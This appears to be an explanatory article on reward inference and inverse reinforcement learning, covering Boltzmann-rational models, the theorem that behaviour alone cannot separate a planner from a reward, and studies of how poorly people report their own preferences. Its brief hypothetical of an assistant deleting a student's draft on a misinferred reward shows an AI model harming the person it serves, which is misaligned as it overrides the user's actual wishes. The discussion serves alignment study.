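# Testing reward inference on simulated demonstrators with known biases

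## What is reward inference, and what counts as getting it right?

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do. An algorithm (the *learner*) observes a person or a program (the *demonstrator*) and estimates a *reward function*, a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how much the demonstrator wants it. The main form of the problem is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. By then, economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for over a decade, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and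 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics. IRL appeals to machine learning researchers partly because many people can demonstrate a task, such as scrambling an egg, when few could write down a formula for doing it well.

### A missed deadline

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to show how much conclusions about what the student wanted depend on what one assumes about the student. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take (psychologists call this the planning fallacy), so the student probably wanted to finish early and got the forecast wrong. But the dates alone also fit a student who overestimated the work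 and wanted to hand in even later, or one who puts too much weight on immediate rewards and enjoys long nights of writing. In the paper's example, an assistant that believes this last explanation deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Suppose the student picks a starting date by adding the number of days they expect the paper to take to the margin $\theta$ they want to leave before the deadline. The student started 30 days ahead, so expected duration plus $\theta$ equals 30. A learner that knows the student expected 14 days gets $\theta = 16$, meaning that the student wanted to finish more than two weeks early. Suppose instead that the paper takes 35 days and the learner assumes the student forecasts correctly. It then gets $\theta = -5$, meaning that the student wanted to finish five days late. If it assumes the student expected 40 days, it gets $\theta = -10$.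 The student's behaviour is the same in all three cases, and the estimates differ only because the learner uses a different account of how the student's preference led to that behaviour.

### From reward to behaviour

Most of the literature states the problem using a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of choice over time. At each step the demonstrator is in some *state* (days left, pages written) and takes an *action* (write, rest). The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, an evening of writing may produce three pages or none. Each step brings some reward, and a *discount factor* gives later rewards less weight.

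A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *planner* is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Reward inference relies on separating the reward from the planner, and a bias is a feature of the planner. In the student's case, the forecast of their own pace is part of the planner, while their wish for a margin is part of the reward.

An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r_\theta(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. (Economists often write $\beta$ for the discount factor, but in reward inference $\beta$ means something else, explained below.) The *reward parameter* $\theta$ is the unknown number or list of numbers that specifies the reward function within a given family, and $\theta^*$ is its true value. For example, in the robotics paper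 *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each feature of a situation that a person might care about. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write the planner as a function $d$, so the demonstrator's policy is $\pi = d(\theta)$.

An optimal planner solves the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\, r_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

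$V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ for someone who acts as well as possible from there on. Inside the brackets, $r_\theta$ is the reward for the present step, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, which $\gamma$ discounts by one step. The sum weights every possible next state by its probability, and the maximum picks the best action. $V$ appears on both sides because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. To solve the equation, one can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge on a single solution, though slowly when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it can take about 460 rounds to reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size. The number of rounds matters because a learner may have to solve the equation again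 for every $\theta$ it considers.

In the planning fallacy, the student solves the equation with the wrong $P$, one in which an evening yields more pages than it really does. Researchers write other biases as changes to the equation's other terms.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inference runs the planner backwards. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard probabilistic form in 2007. The learner begins with a prior $P(\theta)$, its beliefs before it has seen anything, then observes a sequence $\xi$ of states and actions and applies Bayes' rule:

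$$P(\theta \mid \xi) = \frac{P(\xi \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\xi \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The learner uses the planner to compute the likelihood $P(\xi \mid \theta)$. For each candidate reward $\theta$, it computes the policy that a demonstrator with that reward would follow and multiplies the probabilities that policy assigns to the observed actions. It then increases the weight of candidates that make those actions likely.

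Ramachandran and Amir infer a distribution over reward functions because behaviour usually contains too little information to single one out. In their example, a small MDP, the demonstrator keeps returning to one state, which might be for the sake of that state or for either of two others that it sometimes leads to. Many later methods instead choose the single $\theta$ under which the observed actions are most probable (maximum likelihood). Hong, Bhatia and Dragan write in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that this scales better to large problems.

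In both versions the likelihood comes from the planner that the learner *assumes*. If that planner differs from the one that produced the behaviour, the learner is *misspecified*. The learner that assumed the student forecast accurately was misspecified, and its estimate of the margin was off by 21 days. Bayes' rule does not correct this, and more data can make a misspecified learner more confident without making it right.

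### The usual assumption: Boltzmann rationality

Strict optimality makes a poor likelihood. Wherever one action is best, an optimal planner gives every other action a probability of zero, so a single slip by the demonstrator rules out the true $\theta$ for good. Econometricians met a version of the same obstacle, as Rawat and Rust recount: people in what looks like the same state choose differently, and a deterministic rule cannot explain that. The common repair is to assume that the demonstrator is *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing better actions with exponentially higher probability:

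$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a')\big)}$$

$Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the choices approach the optimal ones.

Suppose a learner is observing one of two possible students. The keen student values an evening of writing one unit more than an evening of rest, and the reluctant student values it one unit less. With $\beta = 1$, the keen student writes on 73% of evenings and the reluctant one on 27%. If the learner starts at even odds, it assigns 95% probability to the keen student after three evenings of writing in a row. One evening off then lowers that to 88%, whereas a learner that assumed strict optimality would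 have ruled out the keen student.

Learners need to assume *some* noise so that they can tolerate mistakes, but the exponential form became standard for several reasons. Ramachandran and Amir chose it because it fitted their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". A year later Ziebart and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a closely related model from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least committal distribution that matches the observed behaviour. They were modelling real driving and navigation, where the data are noisy and imperfect. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived the formula for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, and extended it well beyond demonstrations. For example, when a person switches a robot off, the learner can treat this as a choice made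 over letting the robot carry on. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, collects further derivations. One, from Duncan Luce in 1959, starts from the requirement that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. Another, from econometrics, adds a particular kind of random noise to the value of each option and assumes the person picks the highest total.

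The Boltzmann formula can be derived in many ways, which makes it a natural choice mathematically but is much weaker evidence that people follow it. Pitis intends his axioms to prescribe how an artificial agent *should* choose, and he describes a case where Luce's requirement goes wrong. Given eleven equally good answers, ten of them paraphrases of one another, a Boltzmann-rational chooser picks the eleventh only 9% of the time. He also points out that one can never determine $\beta$ by itself from choices, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities the same.

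The student raises a different problem, because the planning fallacy pushes choices the same way every time, whereas Boltzmann noise makes actions less likely the worse they are. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this objection more generally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, citing framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudging of very high and very low probabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's choices between outputs, still usually uses a fixed $\beta$ to represent the overall noisiness of people's answers, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

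### Predicting, recovering, serving

A learner that has watched the student might be right about the student's next action, about the reward function, or about the behaviour that would serve the student best. It can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another.

A learner can predict the next action without a reward function by copying the mapping from states to actions (*behaviour cloning*). It would forecast that the student will start the next long paper 30 days ahead too. All three readings of the student's margin lead to the same forecast, as long as nothing changes.

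The next paper is short, and the student knows for certain that it will take ten days. A learner that inferred a margin of 16 days predicts that the student will start 26 days before the deadline. One that inferred a margin of $-5$ predicts a start five days ahead and a paper that arrives five days late. The clone still predicts a start 30 days ahead. Hong and colleagues recommend inferring a reward instead of cloning the policy because one does not know in advance which environment the result will have to work in. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that even a small change in how noisy the environment is can make a copied policy useless.

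Economists have the same motive. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what people would do under other rates. They found that combining a lower tax on cars with a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise total tax revenue from cars and reduce carbon emissions. Judging whether citizens would be better off requires knowing what they want, so a model that only summarised their behaviour could not have shown this.

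The case for transfer holds for the *true* reward function, but it is sometimes overstated. An inferred reward function may fit the behaviour in one environment and mislead in the next. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumed planners, there is no guarantee that an inferred reward function will transfer, even when the two environments are nearly alike. Demonstrations from more varied environments can help. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments are enough for transfer, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the learner choose the environments itself.

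Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, without recovering that function. This is reassuring if the learner is meant to serve a good expert, but for the student it guarantees only a result about as good as a missed deadline. The student wants a margin of 16 days and faces 35 days of work, so an assistant should have them start 51 days ahead. The student has never started that early, so an assistant that copied them would not suggest it. Serving a biased demonstrator therefore takes a good estimate of what they want, though not a perfect one, since multiplying every reward by the same positive factor would not change the learner's advice.

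Ramachandran and Amir measured two errors, the distance between the inferred and the true rewards, and the value lost by acting on the inferred ones. They could compute both because they had drawn the true rewards at random and had programs act on them. Anyone can check a forecast of the student's next action by waiting to see what the student does, but the other two errors are defined by $\theta^*$. The 16 days in the example were assumed, and no one observing a real student could look that number up. Chan and colleagues raise this difficulty for tests of reward inference on real people, asking how the experimenters found out what those people's reward functions were. This leaves open what standard an inferred reward can be checked against.

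## Why does observed behaviour not show whether the inferred reward is right?

The usual test on real data is to infer a reward function from some of the student's choices and count how many of the remaining choices it predicts. Even a learner that predicted every choice could still have to work out what the person wants. In a 2015 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He called the task of using these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants the "easy goal inference problem", and he thought it was still wide open.

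Christiano argued that as a model of a person becomes more accurate, it ends up as a copy of the person, mistakes included. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show which choices were mistakes, which a learner has to know to do better than the person. So he considered the model of the person's errors "the main affair", and he doubted that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He made an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He did not expect such a model to work for designing a city.

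### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this worry into theorems in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published at NeurIPS 2018). They too give the learner perfect knowledge of the person's policy $\pi$, which in their setting picks one action in each state. The learner also knows the environment. They place no restriction on the planner $p$. A planner and a reward function $R$ are *compatible* with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$, and the learner has to find the right compatible pair.

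Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, there is a planner that produces $\pi$ from that reward function. To prove this, let the planner return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Knowing everything someone does therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Take a student with two actions, writing and resting, who writes while a draft is unfinished and rests once it is finished. Most people would say that the student wants the paper done and plans sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs that fit equally well:

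- The *indifferent* planner returns the student's policy for any reward function, so the reward can be zero everywhere. On this account the student wants nothing and writes by reflex.
- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The matching reward function, $R_\pi$, gives 1 to whatever the student does in each state and 0 to the alternative, as if the student did each thing for its own sake.
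- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is $-R_\pi$. This student dislikes everything they do and reliably picks the worst option.

| Planner | Reward for writing / resting, draft unfinished | Reward for writing / resting, draft finished | Predicted behaviour | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | write, then rest | anything |
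| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | write, then rest | write, then rest |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | write, then rest | rest while the draft is unfinished, write once it is finished |

Watching the student for more evenings would not show which of these accounts is right, but an assistant that acted on the last one would prevent the paper from being written.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask whether an assistant could choose a policy that is safe whichever reward function is right. They measure the assistant's *regret*, which is the value that the best possible policy would have earned minus the value that the assistant's policy earns, both by the person's own reward function. Using a result from Everitt and colleagues, they show that every policy has at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function. For example, suppose the assistant makes a single choice between two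 actions with rewards from −1 to 1, so the worst possible regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is never above 1, but if it favours either action, its expected regret could be higher. Tossing a coin therefore gives the best guarantee, even though it ignores the person's behaviour.

If the planner is unknown, the likelihood in Bayes' rule becomes an average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

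It cannot be calculated until someone supplies $P(p)$, a judgement about which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. Such a preference is usually enough to get around theorems of this kind.

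We can measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with only a short instruction, such as "return this policy and ignore the reward". The complexity of the degenerate pairs is therefore within a small constant, $c$, of that of the simplest compatible pair.

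We can change the sensible explanation in a similar way, by reversing the sign of the student's true reward function and having the planner reverse it back before planning. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, but the reward function is now the opposite of the student's true one.

All this depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take little code, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Even a small $c$ can matter. If a learner halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit of program, a gap of ten bits amounts to odds of about a thousand to one. So a simplicity prior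 might strongly favour the student's true reward over its negative, or the negative over the true reward, only because of how the language handles minus signs.

The proofs establish that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, and they argue for this informally. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers' planner would have to include the size of such effects. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people differ over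 which answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, is the rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple recipe, which they rightly call indicative rather than a proof. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible pair would be only about as simple as its rivals, so simplicity would not single it out.

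Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the result, according to a proof sketch. Asking only for a simple reward function favours the indifferent planner, which is paired with a reward of zero everywhere, and asking only for a simple planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

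### What a prediction test scores

A test on held-out behaviour scores the planner and the reward together. If the predictions fail, at least one of the two is wrong, but the failure does not show which. The reward may still be wrong if the predictions succeed, since all three degenerate pairs would predict any held-out evenings perfectly. This also happens with planners that are not contrived. In a simulated study, the best predictor of the demonstrator's actions recovered almost none of its reward.

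Fixing the planner in advance, say as Boltzmann-rational, does not avoid the problem. Rawat and Rust point out that one reward function then always fits perfectly, namely $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. It generally differs from the true reward because it counts the later benefits of an action as part of its immediate reward. For example, a student who writes only to have a finished paper would appear to like writing.

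A perfect fit also does not confirm that the person plans in the assumed way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that for any policy that gives every action some chance, there is a reward function under which a maximum-entropy agent, a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational agent, would follow exactly that policy. If the person is not such an agent, that reward function may not be theirs.

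Restricting the reward function to a few parameters makes the test somewhat more informative, because most behaviour will then fit badly. But an error in the reward can still offset an error in the planner, as with the student's starting date, which fitted several combinations of margin and forecast.

### The milder ambiguity that more environments can resolve

Researchers knew from the beginning that IRL often has several answers, and much of this ambiguity is less serious. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides it into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity is mostly a matter of units, such as dollars or cents, and never affects what the person does. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two genuinely different reward functions make the same policy optimal in the environment at hand. For example, a student who enjoys drafting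 and one who only wants the paper finished may both write every evening. But if a co-author will finish the paper regardless, only the first student has a reason to keep writing.

Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can choose environments freely needs only a few to remove the experimental ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant when the demonstrator's choices follow the Boltzmann form. However, both results assume that the planner is known, and Amin and Singh assume that the demonstrator is optimal.

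Even when the planner is unrestricted, the co-author experiment can rule out some pairs of planner and reward function. Suppose the student stops writing. A greedy planner with an unchanged reward function predicts that the student will keep writing while the draft is unfinished, so the experiment rules out that pair. It does not rule out the indifferent planner, which can have a separate policy for every environment. Nor does it rule out a student who hates finished papers and free evenings but plans to get as many of both as possible, because minimising the negative of a reward function gives the same behaviour as maximising the reward function in every environment. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann regard their ambiguity as worse than the familiar kinds.

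### What has to come from outside the behaviour

People often agree about what another person wants and when that person is making a mistake. Since the theorems apply to people as much as to algorithms, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People's agreement does not show that these assumptions are true of the person they are judging.

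An assumption of this kind might allow the learner to look inside the demonstrator. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have gone by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he would. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a program, the learner could tell which reward she had by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it was below a half. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning does represent that, and with a human Alice the learner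 would have to find the equivalent in her brain.

Shah and colleagues look for assumptions that a learning algorithm could use, starting with the assumption that a person plans in the same way across sufficiently similar tasks. They add a preference for simple planners. This stops the learner from inventing a new planner for every task, but it still allows the learner to infer that the person is minimising the negated reward. They consider the assumption of shared planning strong, since people may well have different biases in different kinds of task. Checking it against behaviour would require knowing the planner in each task, which in turn requires knowing the reward.

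They next assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. This excludes the student who always picks the worst option, and it is weaker than assuming Boltzmann rationality. But "close to optimal" means close by the person's own reward function, which is unknown. The assumption can also favour the wrong reward. The student who hands in a paper five days late looks closest to optimal if they wanted to be five days late. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same criticism of economists' method of inferring preferences from choices, because someone who misses a goal within their reach did not necessarily want to miss it.

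As an alternative, Shah and colleagues propose starting with some tasks where the learner knows the reward, working out the planner there, and then using that planner to infer the reward in other tasks. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a model to infer the reward directly from behaviour, using examples of both. They prove that with enough data this approaches the best estimate the behaviour allows, provided the behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use. That condition is hard to guarantee for the tasks of most interest, where nobody knows the reward and so nobody can check whether people still plan as they did in training.

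Knowing the reward comes closest to supplying the information that the theorems show is missing from behaviour, but that knowledge has to come from another source. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that estimated servers' beliefs about how their choice of serve affects their chance of winning a game. The study could do this because it assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but the serves alone do not establish it, because a player who wanted to lose and was wrong about which serves lose points could serve the same way. Confidence in the reward comes from knowing what tennis is, but most things people do, such as writing a paper, have no rulebook that fixes what counts as winning. The most direct way to find out would be to ask the person.

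## Why not ask people what their reward function is?

An experimenter could ask a hundred students what margin each of them wanted before their last deadline, give a learner the dates on which they started and finished, and check whether it recovers the margins they reported. Chan and colleagues consider a test of this kind and reject it, because the experimenter would have no way of knowing that the reports were right. An experimenter who misjudged the biases in the students' behaviour, or in their reports, could stay wrong indefinitely. Chan and colleagues give the point only a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument is:

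1. A report can serve as ground truth only if it matches the reward function the person really has.
2. Reporting is something the person does, so biases can distort it, as they can distort any other behaviour.
3. To correct for the distortion, the experimenter needs a model of how people get from what they want to what they report.
4. Testing that model requires people whose reward functions the experimenter already knows.
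5. Reports therefore cannot give the experimenter that knowledge in the first place.

This is a regress, because checking the model of reporting requires knowing the person's true reward, which the experimenter also lacked when checking the model of acting. The two models need not contain the same biases. The planning fallacy makes a student start too late but may not affect their account of the margin they wanted, while a wish to impress a supervisor may distort that account without changing when they start. Reports may therefore be right, but comparing them with behaviour cannot settle whether they are. If the report and the inferred reward disagree, either could be wrong, and if they agree, they may share an error.

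How much this matters depends on how inaccurate people's reports are, which is a question for psychologists. The argument also depends on two disputable assumptions, that a report is useless unless it is ground truth and that a true reward function exists for it to match.

### How well people explain their own choices

In a study from the 1970s, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people answer such questions by finding a plausible cause, such as the knit or the sheerness, rather than by observing their own thinking.

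This mistake is a problem for reward inference because it hides the bias that the experimenter wants to separate from the reward. A tendency to pick whatever one looks at last belongs to the planner, but shoppers who explain their choice by the stockings' sheerness report the effect of that tendency as a liking for sheer stockings, which would be part of their reward function.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves, although their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants'. They also grant that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And they asked participants what had influenced them, not what they wanted. A shopper can be wrong about why they picked one pair and still know that they prefer sheer stockings to thick ones.

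Another experiment they describe, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, shows that accuracy depends on the question. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether the file described her as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, then estimated how each fact had affected each rating. The correlation between their estimates and the real effects was 0.94 for intelligence, 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for liking. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages, so it is little evidence of how well any one participant knew themselves.

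In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remark that nobody had built a research programme on Nisbett and Wilson's famous paper, and they offer their work on *choice blindness* as a remedy. Choice blindness experiments can catch individuals giving reasons for a choice they did not make. In the first experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants spotted the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even after counting what participants said in interviews afterwards, the researchers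 put detection at no more than 26%.

Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that could only apply to the face they had originally chosen, so the real choice still influenced some explanations.

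Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed and were too polite to say so. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many participants in later experiments also missed such manipulations, even when researchers took attention, engagement and social effects into account. The low stakes may be a stronger objection. Few people care much which of two strangers is better looking, and a student would presumably notice if someone handed them a thesis on a different subject. The experiment does establish that a fluent and confident explanation is poor evidence of an accurate one.

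### Better news about self-knowledge, and its yardstick

Self-reports did better in more recent work. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 300 recruits each. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, and each option had nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated by fitting models to the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

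People could have done this by watching themselves choose, without any special access to their own minds. To test that, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer who was paid for accuracy. The choosers' own reports still explained more of the variation in the fitted weights than the observers' estimates did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films.

Morris and colleagues also suggest why earlier studies found less self-knowledge. The researchers in those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results, but only 40% of the participants in the new studies chose that way. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. The earlier researchers had probably assumed the wrong planner, and so blamed people's reports for errors in the fitted weights.

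*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reaches a gloomier conclusion about choosing a school. Participants made 14 choices among sets of three hypothetical schools with seven attributes, including graduation rate and average test score. Their stated and fitted weights correlated at about 0.5 on average, and parents of teenagers did no better than other people. Across four studies, the stated weights would have led to a different school than the fitted ones in 16% to 21% of choices. Farber (2026) found even less agreement in an undergraduate-scale experiment on food, where only 12.9% of 471 people named the factor with the largest fitted weight. But each person made only 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, so noise in the fitted weights may explain part of the disagreement.

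The results for homes and schools are less contradictory than they look. Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights within each person, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and compared people with one another. Knowing only that nearly everybody cares more about a home's size than its decor is enough to do fairly well on the first measure, but it doesn't help on the second. The comparison with observers suggests that this isn't the full explanation. About half of the participants in the studies of homes used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them only lowered the correlations to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which few people do when they rent a home.

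All these studies check people's reports against weights fitted to their choices, which limits what the studies can show about reward functions. Agreement means that people can describe how they chose, but the weights they describe may not reflect what they want. Suppose a renter is always overimpressed by a smart kitchen during a viewing. The fitted weight on kitchens will be high, so if the renter says they chose a flat for its kitchen, the report will count as accurate, even if they spend the next year wishing they had taken the quieter flat.

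Both teams used simulated people to calibrate this measure. Morris and colleagues simulated choices with known weights and confirmed that their models recovered those weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated respondents who chose strictly according to the weights that real participants had stated. These respondents had perfect self-knowledge by construction, but the correlation between their assigned and fitted weights was still only 0.77 to 0.79. The simulation gave the researchers a realistic benchmark for real people, instead of an unattainable correlation of 1.

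### Turning a wish into numbers

Even people who know what they want may be unable to state it as a reward function. A planner adds rewards over time and averages them over possible outcomes, so the numbers for different situations have to be on a common scale. People can usually say which of two outcomes they prefer, but that doesn't determine how much higher its reward should be.

Suppose the student says that finishing two weeks early is best, finishing on the day is second best and finishing late is worst. The numbers 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. The student can take a safe topic and finish on the day, or a risky one with an equal chance of finishing two weeks early or late. The risky topic is worth 5 on average under both sets of numbers, while the safe one is worth 9 under the first and 1 under the second. An assistant that knew only the ranking could not advise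 the student which topic to take.

The textbook way to get the missing numbers is to ask which gambles someone would accept. If the student is indifferent between the safe topic and a 90% chance of finishing early (with a 10% chance of finishing late), then finishing on the day is worth 9 out of 10. But this assumes that the student handles probabilities correctly. Someone who treats a 10% risk as 20% will give an answer that combines their reward with their bias.

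Asking people how important something is runs into another difficulty. Cash and Oppenheimer calculate the fitted weight of attribute $j$ as

$$w_j = 100 \times \frac{\max U_j - \min U_j}{\sum_i \left(\max U_i - \min U_i\right)}$$

where $U_j$ is the list of values that a person places on the possible levels of that attribute. The weight therefore depends on how much the options differ. A parent may care more about safety than about anything else, but if every school on the list is equally safe, safety should have a weight of zero in the choice between them. A parent who answers "extremely important" hasn't made a mistake. They have answered a different question from the one that the formula asks.

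Training does not eliminate these problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, to write a reward function for an agent in a small grid. The agent's task was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have expressed the task perfectly. But 53% of the experts submitted a reward function that made some other behaviour optimal for at least one placement of the food and water.

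One of them reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, and chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Fed** | −0.35 | 1 |

An agent that maximises this reward stands by the water and drinks for ever, because a trip to the food earns less. As a rough example, suppose the food is nine steps away, the furthest it can be on the smaller of the two grids the experimenters used. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Even if it is lucky and reaches the food before it gets thirsty, it earns about 2.7 on the way and about 10 while eating, then loses about 9 walking back thirsty and hungry. The trip earns about 3.7 over 28 steps, whereas staying at the water for that long would earn 8.4, at 0.3 per step.

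The expert had described which states were good, and 83% of the participants did something similar. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Many also tuned their numbers to the algorithm they were using, so their reward functions were partly about the planner too. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a version that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

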